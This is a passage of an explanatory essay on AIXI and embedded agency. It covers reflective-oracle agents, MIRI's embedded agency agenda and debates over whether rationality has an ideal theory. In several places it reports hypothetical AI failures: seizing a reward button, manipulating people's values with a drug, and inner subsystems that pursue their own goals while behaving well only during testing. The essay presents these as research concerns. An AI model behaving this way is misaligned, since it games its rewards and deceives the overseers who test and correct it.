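Thompson sampling could free an agent from this trap, but it might also disable the agent. A proof that the agent ends up with an optimal policy doesn't rule this out, because every policy is optimal once the agent can no longer affect anything. They leave open the problem of how to explore safely, among others.

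### The requirements for a theory of embedded intelligence

In an appendix, Meulemans and colleagues list what a Bayesian theory of embedded universal intelligence should provide. Their framework meets each requirement.

| Requirement | How the framework meets it |
|---|---|
| The theory considers every computable policy, environment and universe | Programs that can consult the oracle include all ordinary programs |
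| Any of these policies, combined with any of these environments, gives a universe in the hypothesis class | One program can run both and pass actions and percepts between them |
| If some agents in a shared environment have fixed policies, the others still face an environment that the theory considers | The same method treats the fixed agents as part of the environment |
| The policies include an agent that plans with a universal prior over the whole class | This holds exactly with a reflective oracle, and as closely as one likes with the inductor |

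Joint AIXI fails the last requirement because its own choices are outside its hypothesis class. Meulemans and colleagues also want the class to include no more incomputable universes than are needed to meet this requirement.

The list restates the critics' claim about representation as a set of requirements, and the framework shows that an agent can meet them. But the list is narrower than the critics' complaint, because Meulemans and colleagues chose the requirements to capture how AIXI and joint AIXI fail. They explicitly leave out the possibility that the agent or the environment might change the agent's policy. A universe in their class can still include a robot whose commands go wrong near a magnet, and a version of their agent that consults its self-model could plan for this. However, they don't provide a way for an agent to decide whether to rewrite its own decision procedure or goals,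 or to ensure that its successor shares its goals, and they name this kind of safe self-modification as a major open problem.

Two other limits concern the oracle. The agents are incomputable, and so are some of their hypotheses. Any practical version, such as a neural network, would probably fail the grain of truth condition, and Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether this would make its predictions slightly or much worse. All the agents must also share one oracle, whose answers already settle how they predict one another. Meulemans and colleagues call this a form of "precomputed consistency" and would like agents to reach approximate agreement without it.

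### What universal-AI researchers now accept

In 2012, when Orseau and Ring were already removing the boundary between agent and world, Hutter still presented AIXI as a gold standard. By 2025 he had co-written a paper on the "embeddedness failures" of universal AI and helped develop the framework described here. Meulemans and colleagues write that treating the agent as part of its environment is "not only a conceptual correction but also a practical one". Hutter had once left open whether AIXI has a model of itself, but their agents have one by definition. This doesn't commit him to the view that a physical AIXI would destroy itself, which Wyeth says he has always rejected. He and his co-authors do concede that AIXI's hypotheses leave something out, and that this can affect how agents predict one another and whether they cooperate.

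In their Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, Legg, Orseau and Wyeth, cite the 2025 framework as the extension that addressed AIXI's inability to consider itself embedded. This is accurate as a claim about representation, because the framework's agents belong to their own hypothesis class. But it doesn't answer everything the critics meant by embeddedness. The framework offers no theory of self-modification and no guidance for agents with limited computing power, and it doesn't prevent an agent from settling into a bad policy because of pessimistic beliefs it never tests.

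These gaps are relevant to the main subject of the DeepMind report, how AI might develop from human-level ability to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe universal AI, the far end of that development, as "theoretically well understood". They discuss four ways AI could surpass human level: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves itself. The 2025 framework is most useful for studying groups of agents, since it was designed to explain how they can predict one another. It helps little with understanding the benefits of more computing power, because its agents already have an unlimited amount, and it leaves open how an agent could safely improve itself.

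## How the objection widened into the study of embedded agency

Self-modification and limited computing power, the two subjects the 2025 framework leaves open, have been central to MIRI's work on embedded agency since 2018. MIRI's original objection to AIXI was much narrower.

### Early complaints

One early criticism from outside the institute was about goals. Wei Dai (2002), who later proposed updateless decision theory, replied to Hutter the day after Hutter announced his theory on a mailing list in April 2002. AIXI's rewards come from its environment, so something in the environment has to judge whether the agent has achieved anything. Dai argued that unless this judge is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find ways to collect reward without achieving anything, much as drug users do. He wanted to move the judging into the agent and let it care about the world directly, including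 things it would never see, such as events after its death. He expected this to be very difficult because there was little theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs. Soares ran into the same difficulty with his diamond example thirteen years later.

Yudkowsky's criticism was about self-knowledge. In 2003, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, he claimed that humans can easily solve some physically possible problems that AIXI can't solve even in principle. Legg guessed that he meant Gödel's statements, which are true but unprovable within a given system of mathematics. Yudkowsky said he did not, and defended AIXItl on this point, since it would learn from rewards to recognize such statements at least as well as a person with the same limits. He had in mind games like the prisoner's dilemma, where he thought AIXItl would defect against its own mirror image because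 it would not recognize the symmetry. (Whether AIXI would in fact defect depends on how much weight it gives to an environment that copies its moves.)

Yudkowsky also valued AIXI as a test for other people's ideas. Because AIXI is completely defined, people can work out what it would do, and nobody can answer an objection by promising to add a feature later. He told the AI developer Ben Goertzel that a person who couldn't spot the danger in AIXI was not ready to build an AI smarter than humans.

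In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky doubted that AIXI should count as a mind, since it "can't even recognize itself in a mirror". Taken literally, this is too strong, because with a camera AIXI could learn that the robot in the mirror moves when AIXI sends commands, although it could not find its own algorithm there. Yudkowsky left the explanation for another time, and in 2011 LessWrong readers were still looking for it.

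### From one formula to a research agenda

Bensinger's posts of 2013 and 2014 finally supplied a detailed critique and extended it from AIXI to Solomonoff induction. *The Problem with AIXI* nonetheless opens by calling AIXI "one of the most productive pieces of AI exploratory engineering" of recent years and credits it with making the discussion more rigorous.

Bensinger worried mainly that Cartesian designs would distract the researchers who cared most about clean, understandable designs, while a cruder project built a dangerous AI first. He was less worried that someone would build a dangerous Cartesian machine, and told a commenter that such designs would probably never become generally intelligent.

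In 2014 and 2015, Soares and Fallenstein made naturalized induction part of a broader technical agenda, which appeared in a book in 2017. Soares's paper on world-models was MIRI's third technical report of 2015. The first report dealt with logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs, and the second with how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe their survey of embedded agency as largely a reorganization of this agenda.

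Demski and Garrabrant define embedded agents as agents that have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything else. They use these four features to divide the subject into four problems. In each problem, an assumption that AIXI makes no longer holds.

| Problem | Assumption of AIXI that it gives up |
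|---|---|
| Decision theory | The world is a function that takes actions as input, so the agent can compare actions by trying each one in its hypotheses |
| Embedded world-models | The agent is big enough to hold every candidate world in full and to work out everything that follows from each |
| Robust delegation | The agent reasons in the same way all its life and never has to trust a more capable successor |
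| Subsystem alignment | The agent is a single unit, with no parts that have aims of their own |

Naturalized induction was Bensinger's entire alternative in 2014. Demski and Garrabrant list it as one of seven topics under embedded world-models. They aren't sure that bridge hypotheses are the right approach to it, and remark that this is "certainly not how we imagine babies learning".

### Five dollars or ten

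Demski and Garrabrant's main example for decision theory is a choice between a \$5 bill and a \$10 bill. AIXI would try both actions in its hypotheses and take the \$10. They consider instead a program that knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays out whatever the program picks. The program looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

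Let $P$ be the statement that the program gets \$5 if it takes the \$5 and \$0 if it takes the \$10. If $P$ had a proof, the program would find it and take the \$5. The first half of $P$ would then be true because the program would get \$5. The second half would be true because the program wouldn't take the \$10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the program can prove this. The logician Martin Löb showed that whenever a system can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, it can also prove $P$. So $P$ has a proof, and if the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the \$5.

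Adding some uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. An agent that nearly always takes the left path might believe it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect going right to turn out badly, because it would be malfunctioning. In Meulemans and colleagues' framework, the agent with linked beliefs never switches for a similar reason.

One remedy is to make the agent take every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. But a random act may have different consequences from a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may choose to overlook it, so the applicant could learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though an applicant with a policy of stealing would not get the job.

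An agent that others can predict may also do worse overall by choosing the best action at each moment. In one game, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always does this, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose \$1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half, and she loses 25 cents each time.

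Updateless decision theory gives the better answer, because its agent does what it would have committed to before seeing the card. But this requires an earlier self that could foresee every situation, and an agent much smaller than its world has to think of new possibilities as it goes along.

### A world too big to hold

Dominance protects AIXI's predictions whether or not the world is computable, and Demski and Garrabrant don't claim that AIXI assumes it is. But the known guarantees about AIXI's actions require the true environment to be in its hypothesis class. Without that condition, a Bayesian agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, and it may be badly wrong about averages, hidden quantities and causes.

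A small agent might still have the correct laws of physics, but it couldn't work out most of what they imply. Bayes's rule raises a hypothesis's weight when its predictions come true, so an agent that doesn't know what a hypothesis predicts can't tell how much weight to give it.

An agent cannot handle mathematical uncertainty just by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and updating them with each new proof, because no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. None of the agent's initial hypotheses is correct, and its beliefs oscillate as it learns more true mathematics. In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed logical induction, which requires only that nobody can exploit the agent's beliefs with bets based on quick calculations. Demski and Garrabrant call it an early attempt to do for mathematical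 uncertainty what Solomonoff did for prediction.

Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines intelligence only by way of an agent "*much*, *much bigger*" than its environment, and such an agent never faces the problems they want to understand. They say explicitly that they are not complaining that nobody can run AIXI. In their comparison, a programmer objects that a theorist's model would take too long to run, and the theorist replies that the model is for understanding something, not for running. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist. They have a related objection to Orseau and Ring's model, in which a kind of superintelligent designer stands outside reality and chooses the agent.

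In 2014, Bensinger blamed the Cartesian boundary itself. The later survey also starts from the fact that a real agent is inside its world, but focuses on the consequences, especially that the agent is smaller than the world and made of parts.

### Successors and parts

A small agent can become more capable by improving itself or building a successor, but then it has to trust something whose choices it can't predict. People trust their future selves in this way when they plan a route through a city without planning each step. An agent that knew every consequence of its beliefs could calculate its successor's behaviour and wouldn't need to trust it. A weaker agent can go wrong in two ways. If it trusts its future self because it trusts everything it can prove, it runs into the contradictions that Fallenstein and Soares studied. If it trusts its future self without a reason, it may put off a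 task forever, each time expecting to do it later.

The successor also needs the right goals. When an agent optimizes hard for any measure of success, the measure tends to stop matching what its designers wanted. One partial remedy is quantilization, in which the agent chooses at random from the better part of a range of actions that its designers trust. Suppose the measure overrates these actions by at most 0.01 points on average. If the agent chooses from the best tenth, the measure will overrate its choice by at most 0.1 points on average, even if all the error lies in that tenth. The limit rises to 1 point if the agent chooses from the best hundredth. But a quantilizing agent has no special reason to build successors that also choose this way.

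Demski and Garrabrant report more success with AIXI's tendency to seize its reward button. In 2011, Daniel Dewey described an agent that evaluates predicted outcomes with its own utility function instead of trying to receive a high score, which is close to what Dai had asked for. Such an agent uses its current utility function to judge any plan to tamper with that function, so the plan scores badly and the agent doesn't carry it out. But if the agent has to learn what people value, it may prefer to give them a drug that makes them want only the drug.

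The fourth problem arises inside the agent. The part that measures progress might mislead the part that forms beliefs, and a subsystem built to make stairs might make them without regard for the rest of the house. Such parts may appear without anyone designing them, because a search through many programs can find one that has its own goal and behaves well only during testing.

Testing alone can't exclude this. Suppose a program must never print a 0, and its owners can only watch what it prints. Of all the programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, one takes longest to do so. This longest delay grows faster with program length than any computable function, so the owners can't calculate in advance how long they would need to watch a program of any given length.

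### What became of the charge against AIXI

As the subject grew, researchers began to treat AIXI as a starting point rather than a target of criticism. Yudkowsky (2015), on the explanatory website Arbital, called it the "perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", comparing it to the idealized objects of introductory physics. He considered it unrealistic but thought nobody could understand more complicated cases without understanding it first. Demski and Garrabrant admit to using AIXI as "a bit of a foil". They also feel that it lets them really understand how Alexei, the video game player, works, and they want to understand Emmy in the same way.

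The claim about behaviour lost most of its importance. In the anvil story, a missing concept leads directly to a disaster. Demski and Garrabrant reject this way of arguing for their research, and write that they don't imagine real systems failing because they are "bad at counterfactuals" or at modelling the world. They note that evolution produced human brains without understanding any of these problems. They worry instead that developers may build powerful AI while using confused ideas of what an agent is. They present the survey's topics mainly as an intellectual puzzle, and don't try to show that safe AI requires the missing theory.

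The foundation claim, by contrast, became broader and less definite. Demski and Garrabrant find dualistic assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational agency and suspect that the basic concepts are wrong. This is harder to test than Bensinger's version. Hardened AIXI is a good answer to the worry that AIXI will drop an anvil on itself, but no theorem of that kind could show that a field's concepts are sound.

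Demski and Garrabrant claim only modest progress for the field. The results on trusting a successor cover only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a good-enough outcome. More generally, they write that they don't understand how Emmy evaluates her options, models the world or herself, or breaks down problems. They have no formula for her comparable to AIXI's, and LessWrong's introduction to the topic describes embedded agency as "not a fully formalized research agenda".

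### Whether "embedded" also means "limited"

The change of emphasis left the word "embedded" with two meanings. The ambiguity came up in a discussion of nostalgebraist's post *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, which began as a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's survey. In it, nostalgebraist doubts that an ideal theory of embedded agents is possible. One commenter objected that the post was really about limited resources. The commenter argued that agents like AIXI can live in uncomputable worlds, and that those using reflective oracles can even model one another.

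nostalgebraist had taken reflective oracles to be a topic in game theory and agreed that they were relevant, but pointed out that the survey uses "embedded" differently. According to Demski and Garrabrant, embedded agents "need resource-limited, logically uncertain updates" and "are non-Bayesian". Both statements are false of reflective AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and updates by Bayes's rule. Yet its designers had created it to be embedded in an important sense, as an agent that can belong to the world it reasons about. nostalgebraist wanted the survey's authors to clarify this.

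The 2019 text repeats both statements. A passage on reflective oracles comes closest to an answer. In it, Demski and Garrabrant credit the oracles with a very general solution to the grain of truth problem and with letting theorists treat agents like any other part of the environment, but they list the need for unlimited processing power as a major limitation. So they seem to regard reflective AIXI as a partial success, with some features of embeddedness but not all. That position is consistent, but it doesn't make their general statements true of every agent contained in its world.

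It would be clearer to distinguish being embedded from being bounded. An agent is embedded if the world computes it and can change it, and bounded if it can't work out everything that follows from its beliefs. AIXItl is bounded but Cartesian. Meulemans and colleagues' agents are much closer to being embedded but are not bounded. A real robot is both embedded and bounded. Genewein and colleagues write that an extension of AIXI has addressed the problem of embeddedness, but unlike Demski and Garrabrant, they use the word in a sense that doesn't require limited computing power.

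nostalgebraist traced the disagreement to two things that people might want from a theory of rationality for embedded agents. It might apply to agents as powerful as the ideal it describes, or to agents of any power, however low. Reflective AIXI is a theory of the first kind. It can explain why reflective AIXI is well designed, but not whether a real robot is.

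## Whether embedded agents have an ideal theory at all

Hutter presents AIXI as the ideal, and Bensinger wanted to replace it with a more naturalistic one, so both assume that there is a correct ideal to find. If nostalgebraist is right to doubt that embedded agents have one, the foundation claim would lose most of its meaning, because there would be no sound theory to build on AIXI or on anything else. The other two claims would survive. The proof that AIXI is missing from its own class doesn't depend on any notion of an ideal, and one can work out what a robot will do next to a magnet without knowing what a perfect robot would do.

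### What an idealization leaves out

Physics students first learn to calculate how a block slides down a frictionless plane. No such plane exists, but the answer is nearly right for a very smooth one, because a little friction changes the block's speed only a little. They can correct the answer later by adding friction.

Some idealizations can't be corrected so easily. In the eighteenth century, Jean d'Alembert showed that a ball moving at a constant speed through a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction) meets no resistance. Air has very little viscosity, yet it slows a real ball considerably. The theory of such fluids is still useful for describing waves on deep water, but it can't explain air resistance because it leaves out the viscosity that causes it.

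AIXI's separation of agent and world is a harmless simplification for some questions but leaves out something essential for others. Suppose a robot's chip sends the wrong command in one cycle out of 1,000, at random, and the robot plans ten cycles ahead with rewards between 0 and 1 in each cycle. It has a 99% chance of carrying out the whole plan correctly, so ignoring the errors changes the expected total by at most about 0.1 out of a possible 10. Better shielding would bring the difference closer to zero. For the question of how to learn about an unknown world, the separation is harmless as long as the hardware is reliable.

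But ordinary AIXI would pay nothing for the robot's shielding, however often the chip fails, because it treats whatever the chip sends as its own choice. Hardened AIXI corrects this by treating the failures as facts about the world, much as one adds friction to the model of a frictionless plane.

Nobody has found a comparable correction for AIXI's unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant want to explain, among other things, how an agent decides when to stop thinking and whether to trust a cleverer successor. An agent that already knows every consequence of its beliefs never faces these decisions. Bensinger objected to AIXI because it is Cartesian, not because it is uncomputable, but by this test its unlimited computing power is the more damaging idealization.

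Economists have had a similar argument about "economic man", the perfectly rational person in their models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bounded Rationality* describes a family of theories that either weaken the ideal conditions or reject them. AIXItl weakens AIXI's conditions, while Soares preferred to reject them and start with agents that can rewrite their own code.

### A benchmark that nobody has to build

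The second of the three AIXI specialists whose comments Bensinger published called the dialogue good philosophy, but thought the separation did no practical harm and would matter only if AIXI became far more intelligent than people. Until then, engineers could ignore it, as they ignore the debate about consciousness. A physical AIXI would observe parts of its own body and build a model that was never perfect but kept improving, and was good enough for speculating about self-modification. Children also start with an egocentric view and slowly learn that an objective one is more useful.

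The comparison with children is reasonable, but it is unreasonable to limit the problem to superhuman machines. In Yudkowsky's anvil story, an agent experiments on itself before it has learned that this is dangerous, and the danger is greatest early in its learning.

The second specialist also said that verbal arguments seldom prove anything, and suggested that mathematicians ask whether the right experience can make AIXI almost certain that it is about to die. The method that Lattimore and colleagues used to build difficult histories implies that it can. An adversary who chooses AIXI's percepts can keep excluding the programs that would continue, until nearly all the remaining weight belongs to programs that stop producing output. But such a history would have nothing to do with anvils, so it doesn't settle what a robot would learn from ordinary life.

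The third specialist saw a different weakness, which is that AIXI and other purely Bayesian agents eventually stop exploring. Researchers had proved that in some computable environments these agents never learn to act optimally, even on average over time. For example, a button that has never given a reward may start to do so after the agent has given up on it. Agents that keep exploring can become optimal on average, which is a weaker standard. The third specialist still expected approximations of AIXI to do very well in the real world, where designers can narrow down the possible environments. The specialist was unsure whether approximating AIXI was the way to build general intelligence, but considered AIXI a useful theoretical benchmark.

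In online discussions, defenders of such ideals have argued that one should solve the easier problem first, since anyone who can't say what an agent should do with unlimited computing power surely can't say what it should do with less. Critics replied that the best AI systems are quite different from AIXI, rather than cut-down versions of it. A defender answered that studying AIXI would still probably yield some insights. Another contributor saw some evidence that large language models approximate Solomonoff induction when they learn from examples in their input, though he described it as very loose.

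The argument for starting with the easier problem works only if that problem still contains the difficulty we want to understand. It works for learning from limited data, which AIXI has to do despite its computing power, but not for deciding what to compute, which AIXI doesn't have to do.

Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* also suggests that AIXI could be used to judge other designs. In it, Rob imagines AIXI running on an indestructible computer and building ordinary AIs to operate in the world. He says it would soon learn not to build Cartesian ones. If so, AIXI could be a good standard for choosing between machines even if it is a bad blueprint for building one. Similarly, in Orseau and Ring's model, designers outside the world choose an agent that lives inside it.

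### Ngo's doubt

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned the assumption that there is an ideal. He described a mindset common in the community around LessWrong, which he called "realism about rationality". People with this mindset expect intelligence to be more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it, but biologists can't do the same for an organism's fitness, because it depends on practically everything about the organism and its surroundings.

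Ngo listed ideas that seem natural to someone with this mindset. Among them are that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general, that there is an ideal decision theory, and that computer programs and their lengths are fundamental to the theory of knowledge. Another is that a given body of evidence justifies one particular degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. He didn't claim that all these ideas were false. But he was less optimistic about formalizing intelligence than about using mathematics in general, because human and animal intelligence is messy, and so are the neural networks that come closest to imitating it.

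Ngo explicitly excluded AIXI, whose one-line formula might make it look like a counterexample, because he regarded it as brute force. In his view, AIXI is no more a simple and powerful description of intelligence than physics is of biology.

The essay grew out of a conversation about morality, in which a friend argued that if someone made Ngo vastly more intelligent, the contradictions in his moral intuitions would make his thinking break down. Ngo answered that there might be no single correct way to scale him up. This bears on AIXI because calling it the limit of intelligence assumes that all agents approach the same limit as they improve.

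In a later exchange with Demski, Ngo said that this limit was what he mainly doubted. Fitness is a perfectly good concept, but "perfect fitness" may not mean anything, and a biologist who started with organisms that live forever and have endless offspring might never have discovered evolution. In the same way, one agent can be more intelligent than another even if no perfect intelligence exists. If the ideal makes no sense, he argued, bringing it down to earth won't help, so if AIXI isn't worth studying, AIXItl probably isn't either. (He admitted that he knew almost nothing about AIXItl.)

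This objection applies more to Hutter's work than to later work at MIRI. Demski replied that he and his colleagues had inherited the notion of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and were trying to take it apart. He cited logical induction, which defines rationality by how an agent with limited resources improves. He agreed with part of Ngo's criticism of AIXItl, and compared AIXItl to forcing "an uncomputable peg into a computable hole". But he still thought AIXI had contributed a fruitful idea by making the preference for simple explanations precise.

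### Useful without being exact

Demski also rejected the idea that his research depended on intelligence being like momentum. He thought intelligence was closer to fitness, and that this was no reason to stop the research. Biologists can't write down an organism's fitness in a simple equation, but the theory of evolution explains why organisms have the features they do. He hoped for a similar theory of agents that would predict in broad terms how an agent will behave before anyone runs it.

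Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that such a theory might exist but doubted that engineers could build much on it. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python doesn't have to think about the underlying machine code, because addition practically always works. Search engines depend on many such layers. An imprecise theory, by contrast, supports only conclusions close to it. Someone with a rough understanding of evolution can see why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but can't build several more layers of engineering on that understanding. Shah suspected, with little confidence, that MIRI's theories would always be imprecise and that real AI systems were at least two layers above them.

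According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, Ngo originally argued that no mathematical theory of embedded rationality exists to be discovered, whereas Shah argued that any such theory would be too imprecise for this purpose.

Daniel Filan thought Shah was too pessimistic. He argued that people have founded successful governments on liberalism, an inexact theory. He also argued that engineers design computers to keep working when some transistors fail, so a theory with known margins of error could support several layers built on it. Shah doubted that a theory of embedded rationality would have margins narrow enough to be useful.

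Demski approached the question as a security problem. Someone who protects a computer system needs only an argument that depends on a few very likely assumptions, not an exact model of every attacker. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build.

Hardened AIXI illustrates Shah's point. Wyeth's equivalence theorem is exact, and the learning guarantees need only one further assumption about the corruption, which is that it is computable. But nobody can build the ideal agent, so any real robot would run an approximation. Wyeth couldn't prove that approximations would interpret their own past mistakes sensibly, and the theory has no known margin of error for them. The theory is still useful because it shows that an agent that remembers what it did can learn a different lesson from a fault than one that recalculates what it would have done. An engineer can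 test that difference on a real machine.

### Where a simple theory could be found

Kosoy gave the fullest defence of a simple mathematical theory of intelligence. She argued that a theory can't be simpler than a description of its subject. Nobody expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent among many, but a general theory of how continents form on planets can be fairly simple. She compared human brains, with their countless details from the accidents of evolution, to Africa, and intelligence in general to the formation of continents.

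She pictured knowledge about intelligence as a tower, with the most general principles on the bottom floor. These include Solomonoff's theory and AIXI, as well as limits on computing power that don't depend on a particular kind of computer. "Polynomial time" is such a limit, because it allows any number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A limit of exactly $245n^3$ steps refers to a particular kind of machine, so it belongs on a higher, messier floor. This partly answers Demski, who had pointed out that a theory that counts steps more finely must depend on the hardware.

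Kosoy added that the right floor depends on what could go wrong. An aircraft designer who worries about lightning needs electromagnetism, while one who worries about exploding fuel needs chemistry. She thought the danger from AI came from a very general feature of optimization, which is that a measure of success tends to stop matching what people want, so in her view safety requires the bottom floor. Ngo objected that general theories yield conclusions too weak to help. The theory of evolution predicts that species evolve faster when predators are around, and its counterpart for AI might predict that agents do better with more computing power. Kosoy had compared the theory she wanted to complexity theory, from which cryptographers can learn what kind of guarantee to hope for, though it doesn't design their codes.

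Another commenter argued that algorithms become more complicated as they get better. The schoolbook method for multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ steps, and the methods that take about $n^{2.8}$ or $n^{2.4}$ steps are successively harder to describe. Kosoy replied that there might be a best exponent that a comprehensible method can reach, or an endless series of ever more complicated improvements, and that a theory could establish which is true. However, multiplying matrices is a much better-defined task than being intelligent.

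Ngo says he now holds something very close to the view he criticized. More recently, he wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he thinks the principles of agency are "scale-free", so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI. Such a theory would have to cover companies and states, which are agents made of other agents and have no single stream of percepts. It would fit Demski and Garrabrant's picture better than it would fit AIXI's formula.

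### How the choice of computer changes the ideal

Even if intelligence has a simple theory, AIXI may not define a single ideal, because the weights in its formula depend on the choice of the universal computer $U$. When Solomonoff's predictor is applied to a computable sequence, changing the computer changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no such limit holds for AIXI.

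They first made AIXI indifferent to everything it does. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of $m$ cycles. Their new computer $U'$ reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask $s$ and runs the rest of the program, $p$, on the old computer:

$$U'(s\,p,\;a)\;=\;U(p,\;a\ \mathrm{xor}\ s).$$

The operation "xor" swaps the action only in cycles where the mask has a 1. All masks have the same length and therefore the same weight. If $p$ gives a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right, half the weight goes to versions in which the buttons work this way and half to versions in which they are swapped, so each button has an expected reward of one half. Experience doesn't change this, because each cycle has its own bit in the mask, and knowing one bit doesn't help predict the next. Every policy is optimal for this AIXI, including pressing buttons at random.

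This computer is very unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the result no longer holds if AIXI's lifetime is extended.

Their other construction is the dogmatic prior mentioned earlier, which has no such limit on the agent's lifetime. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as always doing nothing, and AIXI's usual mixture of environments, $\xi$. Let $\rho$ be an environment that behaves just as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. Now mix the two:

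$$\xi' \;=\; 0.001\,\xi \;+\; 0.999\,\rho.$$

Leike and Hutter prove that a mixture like this is also a universal prior. It gives every environment in AIXI's class some weight, but it weights $\rho$ as if it were very simple. As long as the agent does nothing, $\xi$ and $\rho$ predict the same percepts, so their weights stay at 1 to 999. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, the agent expects at most 0.001 from departing from $\pi$. An AIXI that expects 0.01 from doing nothing will therefore do nothing for the rest of its life, even if it could easily have earned 0.99.

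This undermines the usual arguments that AIXI is optimal. AIXI earns the highest possible average reward only when environments are weighted by its own prior. Under other universal priors, its intelligence score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any two policies that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards one and punishes the other from the first point where they differ.

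Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but that it is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of computer. Extra exploration can reduce the problem, though exploring may be fatal. The bad examples use languages designed to cause trouble, and participants in one online discussion suspected that an ordinary programming language would avoid the problem, but nobody has proved this. Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight to the question of which universal computer is the natural one.

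None of this depends on dualism, but it changes the argument about anvils. Rob and Cyan disagreed about whether a program that exempts AIXI's own hardware from physics is longer or shorter than one that doesn't. The answer may depend on the universal computer, since program lengths do. By mixing in a suitable environment, a designer could make AIXI almost certain from the start that smashing its hardware would end all reward. AIXI's experience would not correct this belief as long as it left the hardware alone. The designer would still have to specify the hardware in a program, which is much harder than naming it in a sentence. The prediction that AIXI will drop an anvil on its head is therefore incomplete until someone says which universal computer AIXI uses.

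In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger wrote that nobody could ever fully solve the problem of ignorance, but that people might fully solve the problem of bias. Leike and Hutter's examples give reason to doubt the hope of eliminating bias too, because they suggest that every universal prior contains some bias and that an agent's own choices can prevent it from ever collecting the evidence that would remove that bias. A naturalized prior over simple universes would also need a language in which to measure simplicity.

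Filan, who hoped for a theory of bounded rationality as neat as electromagnetism, found this kind of dependence troubling and wanted a way around it. Demski took it as a sign that no theory of agency would be that exact. He attributed part of their disagreement to different views of how subjective a theory of rationality should be.

### Whether the problem has one answer

In the post that introduced hardened AIXI, Wyeth raised a related doubt about the critics' demands. He agreed that nobody has a fully satisfying theory of embedded agency, but he wasn't sure that the requirements for one are well-posed enough to have a unique answer.

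Later theories give him some support. Meulemans and colleagues stated their requirements more precisely than anyone before them, and still found two ways to meet them. Agents with a reflective oracle assume that percepts never end, while those with a reflective universal inductor can expect the world to stop. Orseau's equations for teleportation work equally well whether an agent is its location or its program. Each reflective oracle gives a different version of reflective AIXI, and no one has found a reason to prefer one of them.

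More precise requirements might narrow the choice. For example, anyone who requires that an agent be able to expect its own end has a reason to prefer the inductor. But some choices seem to depend on what the designer wants. Whether a copy's rewards should count as the agent's own is partly a question about values, which better mathematics may not answer.

Wyeth concluded that the philosophical problems with AIXI are overstated and that theories of embedded agency should build on it. He guessed that a contrarian streak leads people in the LessWrong community to abandon a whole approach at the first sign of a philosophical limitation. His examples were logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and singular learning theory, though he said he had only passing knowledge of them. He thought any rigorous theory of AI safety probably requires a good understanding of an embedded version of AIXI, at least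 to make an agent's goals refer to the right part of its world model.

The charge of abandoning AIXI is unfair to Kosoy, who counts it as part of her tower's bottom floor. Wyeth's recommendation to start with AIXI also doesn't follow from his doubt that the correct theory is unique. If several theories can be correct, researchers may reach them from several starting points, including MIRI's. The better argument for starting with AIXI is practical. Because AIXI is completely defined, researchers can change a single part and prove what happens, as Wyeth did with hardened AIXI. This approach has worked well for faulty hardware but not for limited computing power, where Wyeth's attempt to have AIXI advise a weaker reasoner failed.
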